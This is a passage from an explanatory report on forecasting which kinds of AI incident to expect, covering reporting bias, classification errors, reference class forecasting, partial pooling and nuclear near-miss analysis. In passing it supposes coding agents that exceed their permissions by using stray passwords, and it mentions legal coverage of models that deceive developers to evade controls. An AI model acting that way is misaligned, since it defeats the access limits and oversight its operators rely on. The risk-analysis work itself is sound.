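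The usual remedy is nowcasting, which estimates the present from incomplete data. If the database normally has only a fifth of a month's incidents by the end of that month, four recorded incidents suggest a true total of 20. Abraham and colleagues adjusted the last four months of deepfake counts and the last six months of vehicle counts. Nowcasting requires past incidents with both an event date and a report date, and it assumes that reporting delays stay the same. It also can't correct a month with no recorded incidents, because multiplying zero by five still gives zero. AIID's founder concluded in a talk at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), that nowcasting is possible "but also super hard".

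When the date of an event is missing, even old incidents can end up in the wrong year. *Whose Risks Count?* dates an incident by the start of the harm if the records include that date, and otherwise by the date the database lists for it.

One event can also generate many reports. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used 3,805 AIID reports that described only 815 incidents. In Abraham and colleagues' data, AIID has 7.5 reports per autonomous-vehicle incident but only 3.8 per deepfake incident. Human editors match reports to incidents, and counting the reports instead would roughly double the number of vehicle cases relative to deepfakes.

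Conversely, one entry can cover many events. Of AIID's 12 entries for 2025 on chatbots and self-harm, six were about individuals, three about safety tests and three about the problem in general. Mengesha and colleagues' software estimated that the 12 entries together covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm. Nearly all of these came from two of the general entries, one on OpenAI's figures for users who show signs of suicidal thoughts and the other on chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harms such as suicide.

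### Errors in sorting

Even a complete record would give the wrong mix if its editors, or the language models that now do much of the sorting, misclassified incidents. Suppose 80 of 100 incidents are frauds and 20 are system failures, and the classifier gets 10% of each wrong. Eight frauds are then recorded as system failures and two system failures as frauds, which gives 74 frauds and 26 failures. This overstates failures by 30% but understates fraud by only 7.5%. Misclassification tends to distort the counts of rare kinds more, because a small fraction of a common kind can be large relative to the total for a rare one.

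MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight language models with two expert reviewers on ten AIID incidents. When sorting incidents into the seven domains, most models matched the experts' joint label about as often as the experts had matched each other before discussing the cases. With only ten incidents, though, one different label changes the agreement rate by ten percentage points.

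The experts often disagreed with each other. Their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for close ratings, was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act. On the AI Act, four of the eight models did worse than chance. MIT then rewrote the instructions, and the best model reached the experts' level. But MIT tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents that had revealed the errors, so the model may do worse on others. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes an earlier spot-check of the tracker, in which about 20% of severity ratings were one or two points away from a human's.

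Agreement was higher in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, with a kappa of 0.76 between two people and of 0.84 and 0.88 between a language model and each of them. However, all three were sorting the ways organisations respond to incidents, which may be easier than sorting the incidents by kind. Agreement also varied widely between the 32 categories, and for one of them the kappa between the two people was only 0.17.

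The effect on counts is clearest in a study from OWASP, an organisation that publishes lists of the main security risks in software. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, had three language models sort 6,639 incidents, mostly security flaws, into 20 categories, and checked samples by hand. Precision, the share of incidents under a label that belong there, was 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips their own instructions to an AI system. It was 13% for weaknesses in the "vector" databases where AI systems look up text by meaning, because the models confused these weaknesses with data tampering.

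Precision can be used to correct a count, together with recall, the share of a category's real cases that the classifier finds:

corrected count = recorded count × precision / recall

If 80 incidents carry a label with a precision of 13%, about ten are labelled correctly. If the classifier finds only half of the incidents that should have the label, the corrected count is about 21. Lambros and Wilson use a more elaborate version of this correction that also tracks the uncertainty in both figures, and for some categories the resulting rank could lie anywhere within a span of ten or more places. They have no measurements of precision for the 342 incidents from AIAAIC, which are the most similar to those in AIID, so the correction for these is based largely on assumptions.

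### The mix in AIID and in the OECD's monitor

If AIID and the OECD's monitor showed the same mix for the same year, that would be only slightly reassuring, because both depend on the press. TechRound (2026) reports a count by the news site Cybernews in which 179 of AIID's 346 incidents in 2025, or 52%, involved deepfakes. The OECD's monitor tracks the share of media coverage that each of its 14 themes receives. That share isn't comparable with AIID's 52%, because a single scandal with a thousand articles can dominate it. The OECD describes the monitor as a tracker of "media discourse", and notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news even though they seem to be getting more attention.

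Mengesha and colleagues found that entries about chatbots and self-harm rose from 2 to 12 in AIID and from 8 to 77 in the OECD's monitor between 2024 and 2025. Excluding duplicates and general stories, the monitor's count rose from 1 to 3. The measured increase was therefore sixfold, almost tenfold or threefold, depending on the database and how thoroughly it was cleaned.

The choice of database also affects the overall mix of incidents. Before narrowing its analysis to 1,901 incidents, *Whose Risks Count?* identified 9,001 in AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. Of these, 6,129 (68%) were only in the OECD's monitor. If deepfakes made up a fifth of those 6,129 incidents and half of the other 2,872 (both invented shares), they would make up about 30% of the combined record.

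### What the corrections need

Forecasters need exposure figures only when use changes, because past counts already reflect past use. Between December 2020 and November 2024, AIID recorded 39 autonomous-vehicle incidents while self-driving cars covered 23.4 million miles in California, a rate of 1.67 per million miles. If the mileage doubles and the rate stays the same, a forecaster should expect twice as many incidents. The rate is imprecise because some of the 39 incidents happened outside California.

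Most kinds of incident have no measure of exposure equivalent to mileage. Mengesha and colleagues prefer direct measurements of exposure, then estimates from partial sources, then expert judgement. They recommend giving no estimate if the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. Their method could not establish a trend for AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because attackers don't declare their attempts and failed attacks go unreported.

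Mandatory reports can bring the reporting rate close to 100% for the kinds they cover, but adding them to a database would distort the mix further. If California's 793 collisions were added to AIID, self-driving cars would make up about a third of it, because no other kind has such a complete record. It is better to use mandatory reports to estimate the reporting rate for their kind and then correct AIID's count. Correcting the whole mix would require such reports for every major kind, which current laws are far from providing. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's AI Act doesn't require authorities to publish the reports they receive, and California's law on frontier AI covers only a handful of developers and the most serious events. Voluntary reports are no substitute for mandatory ones. *The Agent Incident Registry* cites NASA's statement that its voluntary reporting system for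 aviation can't be used to estimate total frequency or a stable trend.

Even when the reporting rate is unknown, a count can still serve as a lower bound, as long as the recorded incidents are genuine, distinct and of the right kind. Mengesha and colleagues use AIID this way, and also argue that a reporting bias cancels out in comparisons over time if it stays constant. It may not stay constant. In the Cruise suspension, for example, press coverage rose just as collisions fell.

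A lower bound on the number of incidents of one kind also doesn't establish that kind's share of the total. There were at least 83 cases of misuse in 2024 and at least 132 incidents of other kinds, but misuse could have made up almost any share of the true total. A forecaster can still calculate how much the share depends on the reporting rates. If misuse was three times as likely to be recorded as everything else, its true share was 17%, not the recorded 39%. If it was a third as likely, its true share was 65%. Evidence that the reporting rates differed by at most a factor of 1.5 in either direction would narrow the range to between 30% and 49%.

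## Choosing the reference class

Suppose a company gives a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs programs on its own) write access to its customer database and wants to know what kind of failure to expect. Even with complete and unbiased records, it would have to decide which past incidents to count. It could count all AI incidents, only those involving earlier coding agents, ordinary software outages, or failures by human contractors with the same access. These classes have different base rates, and the data alone don't settle which is right. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

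In 1876, the logician John Venn considered the probability that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, would live to sixty-one. Smith belongs to the groups of fifty-year-olds, Englishmen and people with tuberculosis, and these groups die at different rates.

Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher who named the problem, recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. For Smith, that would be fifty-year-old Englishmen with tuberculosis, if the records contain enough of them. How many are enough depends on how much error the forecaster can accept. The rule doesn't help the forecaster choose between two overlapping classes when neither contains the other. Suppose that agents from one developer exceed their permissions in 30% of their incidents, while agents in banks do so in 5% (both figures are invented). If a bank installs that developer's agent, and nobody has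 recorded an incident involving that developer's agents in a bank, the forecaster can't use the rule to choose between 30% and 5%.

The philosopher Alan Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of every main account of probability have this problem, not just the account that defines probability as a frequency. For example, someone who treats probability as a personal degree of belief can be 20% sure of something without choosing a reference class. But if their beliefs only have to be consistent with one another, 2% or 90% would be just as acceptable. If they also want their beliefs to match observed frequencies, they have to decide which frequencies to use. Hájek himself holds that every probability is relative to a condition, such as "given that the agent works in a bank". On this view, the 30% and the 5% are correct answers to different questions,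 but he concedes that people still have to decide which one to act on.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that choosing a reference class is less of a problem when someone makes many predictions at once, although statistics alone can't settle the choice for a single case. Suppose two insurers use different reference classes to forecast failures in 1,000 deployments, and disagree strongly about 300 of them. The outcomes of those 300 will show whose forecasts were better, but a company with one agent has too few outcomes to make that comparison.

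### The outside view

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells the story of a team, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, that was developing a new school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. When then asked how comparable teams had fared, the team's curriculum expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

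The expert had known about the other teams when he made his estimate, but had not used this knowledge. He had taken the inside view, which starts from the details of the case, rather than the outside view, which starts from the results of similar cases.

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, described how to combine the two. In their example, an expert expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, in a category where the average is 4,000. The expert believes he could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time. Pure guessing would succeed 50% of the time, so Kahneman and Tversky rescale the 80% to 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, where 0 means no skill and 1 means perfect foresight. The corrected forecast keeps 60% of the distance between the average and the expert's own estimate:

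4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies

Where records of past predictions exist, Kahneman and Tversky prefer to calculate the skill of the predictions from those. In their example of predicting a new book's sales, they suggest comparing it with books on the same topic. The class of all hardcover novels is large, but its books are very different from one another. Books by the same author are more comparable, but there are few of them, and the new one may sell far more or fewer copies than any of its predecessors. Kahneman and Tversky presented the whole procedure as a suggestion that nobody had yet systematically evaluated.

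Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, developed a version for budgets, and the UK government adopted it in 2004. The forecaster chooses a class of completed projects, works out how far each one exceeded its budget, and uses those overruns to adjust the new budget. Of the 172 road projects in his data, 80% overran by at most 32%. A planner who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget therefore adds 32%, so an estimate of £100 million becomes £132 million. For railways, the same chance requires adding 57%.

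The first recorded use of these figures was for a tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters expected it to cost about £320 million, including a reserve. Reviewers added 57% to the basic cost of £255 million and arrived at £400 million. The tram opened in 2014, three years late, and cost £776 million, or about £628 million in 2004 prices, although its route differed from the original plan. Part of the error probably came from the reference class, because Flyvbjerg's percentages applied to projects when the decision to build was made, and the reviewers warned that the tram was at a much earlier and riskier stage.

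One bad result doesn't discredit reference class forecasting, since one project in five should exceed a budget that has an 80% chance of being enough. But Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic (2010), in *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches*, noted that little broader evidence existed, even though more and more organisations were using the method. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, then used data from real projects to compare it with the most common alternatives, including Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs through a project many times with random costs and delays. They found that reference class forecasting performed best for both cost and time.

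These results may not carry over fully to AI incidents. Project budgets tend to be too low. In Flyvbjerg's data, costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 20% for roads and 45% for railways, so even a crude reference class should improve most budgets. Forecasts of the kind of AI incident have no obvious bias in one direction, since a forecaster could overestimate the chance of fraud as easily as underestimate it.

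### Four classes for one coding agent

The table applies four reference classes to the company's coding agent. AIID has 215 incidents for 2024, of which 83 fall under malicious actors and misuse, 40 are system failures, and 92 are in other domains. These counts are real, but the division of the 40 system failures between the first two columns is invented.

| Reference class | Exceeding permissions | Error within permissions | Malicious use | Other | Total |
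|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier coding agents (all invented) | 3 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 20 |
| All AI incidents of 2024 | 11 (invented) | 29 (invented) | 83 | 92 | 215 |
| Software outages (all invented) | 0 | 140 | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| Human contractors (all invented) | 12 | 20 | 16 | 2 | 50 |

A forecaster who used all AI incidents as the reference class would give malicious use a 39% probability and an ordinary error 13%. In the other three classes, ordinary errors are the most likely kind, at 60% for coding agents, 70% for outages and 40% for contractors.

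The 39% is misleading here because it mostly reflects scams and targeted attacks on people, which have little to do with an agent that maintains a database. Software outages are closer to what might go wrong, since the agent might run a faulty update that wipes a column of addresses. But conventional software usually stops when it lacks a permission, while a coding agent may find a password in a file and carry on. We can't estimate how often this happens from ordinary outages, however many we count.

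Contractors, like AI agents, can use a stray password, which makes them a better guide to this kind of failure. They are a worse guide to theft, because some contractors steal data to sell it, and an agent has no obvious use for the money. Contractors also work more slowly than agents, so a supervisor has more time to notice a mistake before it spreads.

Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) quotes an interview in which Kahneman recommended trying several classes. If they roughly agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they don't, it needs more thought. In the table, an ordinary error is the most likely failure in three of the four classes, but their shares for exceeded permissions range from 0% to 24%. Agreement is weaker evidence when classes share cases, as coding-agent incidents and AI incidents do.

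### Choosing a class to suit the answer

The estimates range from 0% to 24%, so people can pick the reference class that gives the answer they want. Without falsifying any numbers, the agent's vendor could cite software outages to claim that exceeded permissions are practically unheard of, and a competitor could cite contractors to claim that such incidents are common.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued in a mailing-list exchange with the economist Robin Hanson that people who already have an answer in mind will be biased about which cases and classes they consider relevant (quoted in Hanson, 2005, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*). Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for the school curriculum because other teams had attempted nearly the same thing, which made the class obvious, but he regarded the result as an analogy when the forecaster had to invent the class. He later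 proposed a test, which is that the new case should not differ from the members of the class more than they differ from one another. A coding agent fails this test when the class is contractors, because they are all human and the agent is not.

Other kinds of reasoning can also gain credibility from the method's name. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* treats "outside view" as another term for reference class forecasting, but it also cites *Taboo "Outside View"*, a 2021 post by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. By then, people were also using the term for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts and distrusting claims that sound strange. Any of these may be reasonable, but the evidence from construction budgets doesn't support them.

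Hanson agreed that leaving out cases because of the answer they would lead to can bias a forecast. But he thought the inside view was so often bad that even a crude outside view would typically be a big improvement. The paper they were discussing, by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, warned of the opposite error to Yudkowsky's: people treat important decisions as unique even when they have information about similar ones.

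Both errors are easier to avoid if the forecaster writes down the class, and the reasons for it, before counting the incidents in it. Publishing the result for every plausible class also helps, because a reader who sees both 0% and 24% can tell how much the result depends on the choice of class.

### Combining classes

A forecaster doesn't have to rely on a single class. Earlier coding agents are the closest match for the company's agent, but the table contains only 20 of their incidents. The 215 AI incidents are more numerous and mostly less relevant. Partial pooling gives some weight to each. If k of the n incidents in the narrow class are of a given kind, and the share of that kind in the broad class is p₀, the estimate is

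(k + m·p₀) / (n + m)

where the forecaster chooses m. Three of the 20 coding-agent incidents involved exceeded permissions, compared with about 5% of all AI incidents. With m = 20, the estimate is

(3 + 20 × 0.05) / (20 + 20) = 4/40 = 10%.

This is similar to smoothing by added counts, except that the m imaginary incidents have the same mix as the broad class instead of an even split.

m is the number of narrow-class incidents at which both classes count equally. Here n and m are both 20, so the estimate is halfway between 15% and 5%. With m = 5 it would be 13%, and with m = 100 it would be 6.7%. As with smoothing, the choice of m matters less as incidents accumulate. If agents had exceeded their permissions in 30 of 200 coding-agent incidents, m = 20 would give 14%, close to the raw 15%.

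The right value depends on how much one type of AI system differs from another. In the standard model behind the formula, the true shares for different types of system follow a beta distribution around p₀. Their standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from p₀, is

√(p₀(1 − p₀) / (m + 1)).

For p₀ = 5% and m = 20, this is 4.8 percentage points. A forecaster who chooses m = 20 therefore assumes that the share of exceeded permissions typically differs by about five points between, say, coding agents and hiring software. If the typical difference were ten points, m should be about 4, and the estimate for coding agents would rise to 13%.

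Partial pooling has the same form as Kahneman and Tversky's correction for book sales. Their forecast was the average plus 0.6 times the distance from the average to the expert's estimate, and the pooled estimate is 5% + 0.5 × (15% − 5%). The weight in the sales forecast measured the expert's skill, while the weight in partial pooling is n/(n + m), which grows with the number of incidents, n.

A hindcast can help to set m. The forecaster might take the incidents that the database held at the end of 2024, calculate shares with several values of m, and see which value gave the incidents of 2025 the highest probability. Suppose that 4 of the next 40 coding-agent incidents involved exceeded permissions. The 10% forecast from m = 20 would have made this result about 1.5 times as likely as the raw 15% from m = 0. That is weak evidence, so the forecaster should repeat the comparison for many types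 of AI system and choose the m with the best overall result. The starting data must exclude incidents that editors added after 2024, even if they happened earlier. The chosen m will fit the incidents of 2025 partly by luck, so a better test is how well it predicts those of 2026.

Partial pooling also carries over biases from the broad class. For malicious use, the same calculation raises the estimate from 20% to 29%, because so many of the 215 AI incidents are scams. Lowering m would reduce the problem but also discard useful information about other kinds of failure. It is better to calculate p₀ after removing the incidents that could not happen in this deployment.

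The broad share, p₀, can itself be an average of the shares in several classes. With equal weights for all AI incidents (5%), outages (0%) and contractors (24%), p₀ is about 10% and the pooled estimate for exceeded permissions becomes 12%. The equal weights are a judgement, but readers who disagree with them can at least see them.

### Testing a class

A forecaster can read a sample of past incidents from the class and ask whether the same sequence of events could happen in the new deployment. If it could for only 10 incidents out of 50, the class is too broad. But requiring incidents to share more features with the deployment leaves fewer cases. Servranckx studied this trade-off in project management, using 52 real projects to measure how six properties, alone and in combination, affect forecast accuracy. The same could be done with AI incidents, using properties such as the type of system,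 its permissions and the industry.

Exposure should be similar as well, because different uses create opportunities for different failures. Suppose earlier coding agents could change live data in only a tenth of their runs, and 6 of their 20 incidents were damage to live data. The company's agent can change live data in every run. If the risk per opportunity stays the same, such damage becomes ten times as frequent, while other incidents remain as frequent as before. There would then be 60 incidents of damage to live data for every 14 others, so their share would rise from 30% to 81%. Partial pooling would not reveal this, since both the narrow and the broad class may consist mainly of systems with fewer permissions.

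Comparing classes also requires that their incidents be reported at similar rates. Customers notice an outage within minutes, whereas a company that catches a contractor copying files may dismiss him quietly. Detection varies even among technical failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A class built only from automatic alerts would miss such incidents, and would probably miss more of some kinds than others.

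Legal definitions of an incident also differ. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has occurred. California's law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, even if no harm follows. A case in which an agent evades a control without causing damage could therefore appear in California's records but not in the EU's.

Finally, the mix should be reasonably stable as models become more capable. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) found some degree of malicious intent in 8 of the 92 incidents that AIID then held, which put the share below 10% if those cases were representative. It even counted two cases in which the supposedly malicious party was software, such as bots that kept reversing each other's edits on Wikipedia. In 2024, malicious actors accounted for 39% of incidents. Different people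 sorted the two sets under different definitions, but that is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

A forecaster can look for such shifts by dividing a class by model generation. If all three cases of exceeded permissions came from the newest 10 of the 20 coding-agent incidents, their share rose from zero in the older half to 30% in the newer half, although it is 15% overall. With so few incidents, this could be chance, but it is a reason to give older cases less weight.

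Improvement in one respect can also change the mix of incidents. If newer models make half as many ordinary errors and nothing else changes, the 12 errors in the table become 6. Exceeded permissions then make up 3 of 14 incidents, or 21%, although they are no more frequent than before. Categories can become outdated too. Sidhu and colleagues note that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a list of technologies from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

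### Systems without precedent

Some people doubt that advanced AI has any valid reference class. In the exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that an outside view needs cases that are close to independent draws from the same distribution, and that no past situation was similar enough to show when AI would arrive. His claim was about timing, but a similar argument applies to kinds of failure, since new abilities can cause failures unlike any on record.

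Hanson replied that one could collect past predictions of supposedly unprecedented events and count how many came true. Yudkowsky considered this class biased because anyone who chose it would already know roughly what the data would show. He asked why one shouldn't instead use predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. Hanson's class would in any case provide little information about how an AI system might fail.

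Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some forecasts are "essentially unique", such as the date of a cure for leukaemia, but noted that asking a different question sometimes makes cases comparable. The costs of developing two unrelated technologies have little in common, but the projects may exceed their budgets by similar percentages because people make similar mistakes in planning.

A forecaster of AI incidents could do something similar by asking how much the mix of failures changed with each earlier generation of models. Those generations can serve as the reference class even if the newest one has unprecedented abilities. Suppose, for illustration, that on average 20% of the incidents in a generation's first year were of kinds nobody had recorded before. The forecaster would reserve 20% for new kinds and reduce the other shares in proportion, so the 10% for exceeded permissions would become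 8%. This assumes that the next generation will differ from the last by about as much as earlier ones differed from their predecessors. That seems a reasonable starting point for the company's coding agent, but 20% would probably be too low for a system that improves far more in one step than its predecessors did.

Flyvbjerg acknowledges that the outside view may miss outcomes beyond all precedent. Kahneman and Tversky considered this acceptable in most situations, because a forecaster who tries to identify exceptional cases will wrongly label many ordinary ones as exceptional. Their reasoning suits a publisher, who loses money on every supposed bestseller that fails. But the company with the coding agent should back up its only customer database even if no earlier agent has ever deleted everything, because a backup it never needs costs little compared with losing the database.

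## Near misses as evidence of the kind of failure to come

A company that has never lost its customer database has no past losses to learn from, but it may have had near misses, such as an AI agent deleting a test copy of the database or a reviewer stopping a faulty update. Near misses are usually more common than disasters, so they provide a larger sample. They indicate what kind of disaster to expect only if both have the same causes in similar proportions, an assumption safety researchers call the common cause hypothesis.

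### Heinrich's ratios

The hypothesis comes from a 1931 book on industrial accidents by H. W. Heinrich. He estimated that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a disabling injury. He also assigned causes to 50,000 accidents and concluded that harmless and serious ones mostly had the same causes. Wright (2002), in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, notes that Heinrich allowed only one cause per accident, apparently chose them all himself, and didn't check whether others would choose the same ones.

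Later researchers found very different ratios. Frank Bird, who studied 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies, counted 600 events that caused no loss for every serious injury, and a West German study estimated 70,000 near accidents for every death. The ratio depends on the type of work. Railway maintenance workers, for example, tend to have either near misses or fatal accidents, with little in between.

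The ratio also differs between causes, which matters more for forecasting the kind of accident. The 1980 edition of Heinrich's book, which had two co-authors, rejected the common cause hypothesis for this reason. Handling materials accounted for 25% of temporary disabilities but only 6% of deaths and permanent total disabilities. Electricity accounted for 13% of deaths and permanent total disabilities but almost no temporary ones. A forecast of the worst accidents based on temporary disabilities would have overestimated the share due to handling materials about fourfold and missed electricity.

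Wright replies that the ratio of minor to serious accidents has no bearing on whether they share causes. This is correct if the ratio is the same for every cause. If it isn't, the mix of causes changes with severity. Let n_k be the number of near misses from cause k, and e_k the number of disasters per near miss from that cause. The share of disasters due to cause k is then

n_k e_k / Σ(n e).

Suppose a chemical plant has 300 harmless falls on stairs and 10 harmless gas leaks in a year, and there is one death for every 10,000 such falls and every 100 such leaks (invented figures). The expected deaths that year are 0.03 from falls and 0.1 from leaks. Leaks are about 3% of the near misses but account for about 77% of the expected deaths.

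According to Wright, the safety researcher Andrew Hale found that nearly all the lost-time injuries at a Dutch chemical plant were unrelated to the chemical process and happened during activities such as walking or using the stairs. Hale concluded that each type of accident needs its own ratio, and that only near misses that could have become serious are likely to share causes with serious accidents. Dekker and Pitzer (2015), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, observe that large fatal accidents sometimes surprise industries that measure their safety by the absence of minor ones.

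### Tests of the hypothesis

Wright reviewed the earlier tests and found that most had compared something other than causes. At a Shell site in Texas, 29% of major injuries and 28% of minor ones had happened while people were assembling or dismantling equipment, and one study took this similarity as support for the hypothesis. But what people were doing at the time doesn't explain why anything went wrong.

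A study of 371 errors in blood transfusion found that near misses that could have killed or injured a patient had similar causes to errors that did. Near misses that would have been harmless anyway had different causes from actual errors that did no harm. This fits Hale's view, but someone has to judge which near misses could have been serious. British railway staff who rated their own reports thought a third of the incidents could have killed someone.

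For her own test, Wright collected 240 incidents from one British railway company. Seventeen had killed or injured people, 25 had caused only damage, and 198 were near misses. She coded each incident with one or more of 21 possible causes, such as inattention, fatigue or poor training, and assigned 750 causes in total. She then compared each cause's share across the three groups.

Only three of the 21 causes differed significantly in frequency. Training, procedures, and knowledge-based errors, which people make when they lack the knowledge to handle a situation, were all more common in the incidents with deaths or injuries than in the near misses. Wright regarded this as qualified support for the hypothesis.

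The support is weaker than three out of 21 suggests, because with only 17 incidents in the most serious group, even large differences can fail to reach significance. Technical causes made up about 5% of all causes in that group and 14% in the near misses, but the difference was not significant. Wright also set a stricter threshold than usual because she was making many comparisons. This is a normal precaution against false alarms, but it made the hypothesis more likely to pass. At the conventional 5% threshold, two of her four broad groups of causes would have differed significantly.

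The investigations weren't equally thorough either. The company held formal inquiries into the most serious incidents, whereas many near misses came from confidential reports by staff. Wright found an average of 4.6 causes per incident for the most serious incidents and 2.9 for the near misses. A formal inquiry is more likely to uncover bad training or procedures, so some of the differences she did find may be due to how the incidents were investigated.

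*Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) repeated the test on Dutch trains that had passed a signal at danger and found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses. The match is less surprising than it would be for railway incidents in general, because every case began with the same mistake, and whether a train then hits anything depends largely on what is on the track ahead.

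Counting causes one at a time also doesn't show whether they combine in the same way in near misses and accidents. Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020), in *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses*, therefore reformulated the hypothesis as the claim that similar networks of factors contribute to both. On the evidence so far, near misses are a reasonable guide to the causes of accidents of the same type, but a poor guide to what type the next serious accident will be.

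### How nuclear regulators weigh a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) avoids relying on a single ratio by estimating how close each near miss, which it calls a precursor, came to damaging the reactor core.

Near-miss records for nuclear plants are unusually complete. The law requires plants to report every failure of a safety function, and NRC inspectors work permanently at each plant. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, considers compliance virtually absolute. Reporting therefore hardly distorts the mix of failure types in those records.

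The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how analysts calculate the probability that an event would have led to core damage. Reviewers first discard about 85% of the reports as unimportant. For the rest, analysts use a model of the plant that contains event trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a loss of power, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. The analysts set the probability of everything that went wrong to 1 and keep the usual failure probabilities for everything else. They also allow for the chance that the crew would have repaired a fault in time.

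If a safety component was out of order but was not needed during that time, the analysts instead calculate how much the defect raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. In either case, the result normally has to be at least one in a million for the event to count as a precursor, and the NRC calls it significant from one in a thousand. Plants filed 165 reports in 2024, and reviewers discarded 141 of them, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Nine of the remaining 24 were precursors, and inspectors found one more that no plant had reported this way.

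An event at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio illustrates the calculation. On 24 September 1977, a false signal cut off part of the water supply that carried heat away from the reactor. The pressure rose and a relief valve opened, as intended, but it stuck open after opening nine times. According to an NRC data sheet, the cause was a relay missing from the valve's control circuit. Coolant escaped through the valve, and pressure in the reactor fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes, according to another NRC document.

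In a simplified event tree, core damage requires two further failures:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The relief valve sticks open | 1 (it happened) |
| The operators fail to close a backup valve | 0.05 |
| Emergency cooling fails | 0.02 |

The product is 0.001. The last two probabilities are invented, but the result matches the NRC's rating of the event.

The 0.02 has to be the probability that emergency cooling fails when the operators have already left the backup valve open. They would probably leave it open because they didn't know that coolant was escaping, and in that case they might also think the emergency cooling was unnecessary and switch it off. If they did so half the time, the probability of core damage would be 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, which is 25 times as high as with 0.02. The operators at Davis-Besse did switch off the emergency cooling, because a high water level in one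 part of the system made it look as if the reactor had recovered.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its water supply, and then a relief valve stuck open. A light on the control panel showed that the valve no longer had power, and the operators assumed it had closed. They cut back the emergency cooling. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, the reactor lost more than a third of its coolant in the first 100 minutes, and the core was badly damaged.

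Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the 1977 event, later wrote about the Three Mile Island accident in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. An editor's introduction to the piece describes the two events as starting almost identically. Between them, a licensing manager was warned in an internal memo that operators must keep emergency cooling at full flow until it could make up for the reactor's heat.

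There had also been a warning at Three Mile Island itself. On 29 March 1978, almost exactly a year before the accident, an electrical failure opened the same reactor's relief valve. According to the NRC, the operators didn't notice because the control room had no indicator of the valve's position. After four minutes the power came back and the valve closed.

The method for analysing such events already existed. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study produced the first probabilistic risk assessment of commercial nuclear power plants. In September 1978 a committee that reviewed the study for the NRC recommended that the agency use the same method to analyse precursors as they occurred. The NRC set up its programme in the summer of 1979, a few months after the accident.

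An earlier start might not have led to the right forecast. The NRC has since rated 15 events from 1977 and 1978 as significant precursors. Valves had stuck open in three of them, including the one at Davis-Besse, so a simple count would have given this kind of failure a 20% share. But those three events have low probabilities of core damage, and weighting all 15 by that probability reduces the share to about 2%. The list also omits the 1978 valve failure at Three Mile Island, which most resembled the accident.

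A single event at the Rancho Seco plant in California makes up 78% of the weighted total. In March 1978, faulty instruments indicated that a steam generator held enough water, so the operators were slow to restore its supply and it boiled dry. A forecaster who sorted events by the equipment that failed would have given little weight to stuck valves, while one who sorted them by what misled the operators would have expected an accident in which the crew misread the state of the reactor. The accident at Three Mile Island involved both a stuck valve and a crew that misread the reactor, so the success of the forecast would have depended on the categories the forecaster used. This hindcast is also generous to the forecaster, because the NRC calculated the ratings after the accident.

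The NRC identified 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the combined risk. A forecast based on the number of precursors would give the other 72 far too much weight, while a forecast weighted by risk depends heavily on whether the analysts rated these two correctly.

Precursors can also help estimate how often disasters will happen. Sattison reports that analysts found 169 precursors in about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979. These implied severe core damage about once in every 430 years of a reactor's operation, or about once every four years across a hundred reactors. The estimated rate for 1980 and 1981 was about 14 times lower. The number of precursors per year had hardly changed, but they were less serious, partly because plants had added safeguards after Three Mile Island.

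### Near misses in AI law

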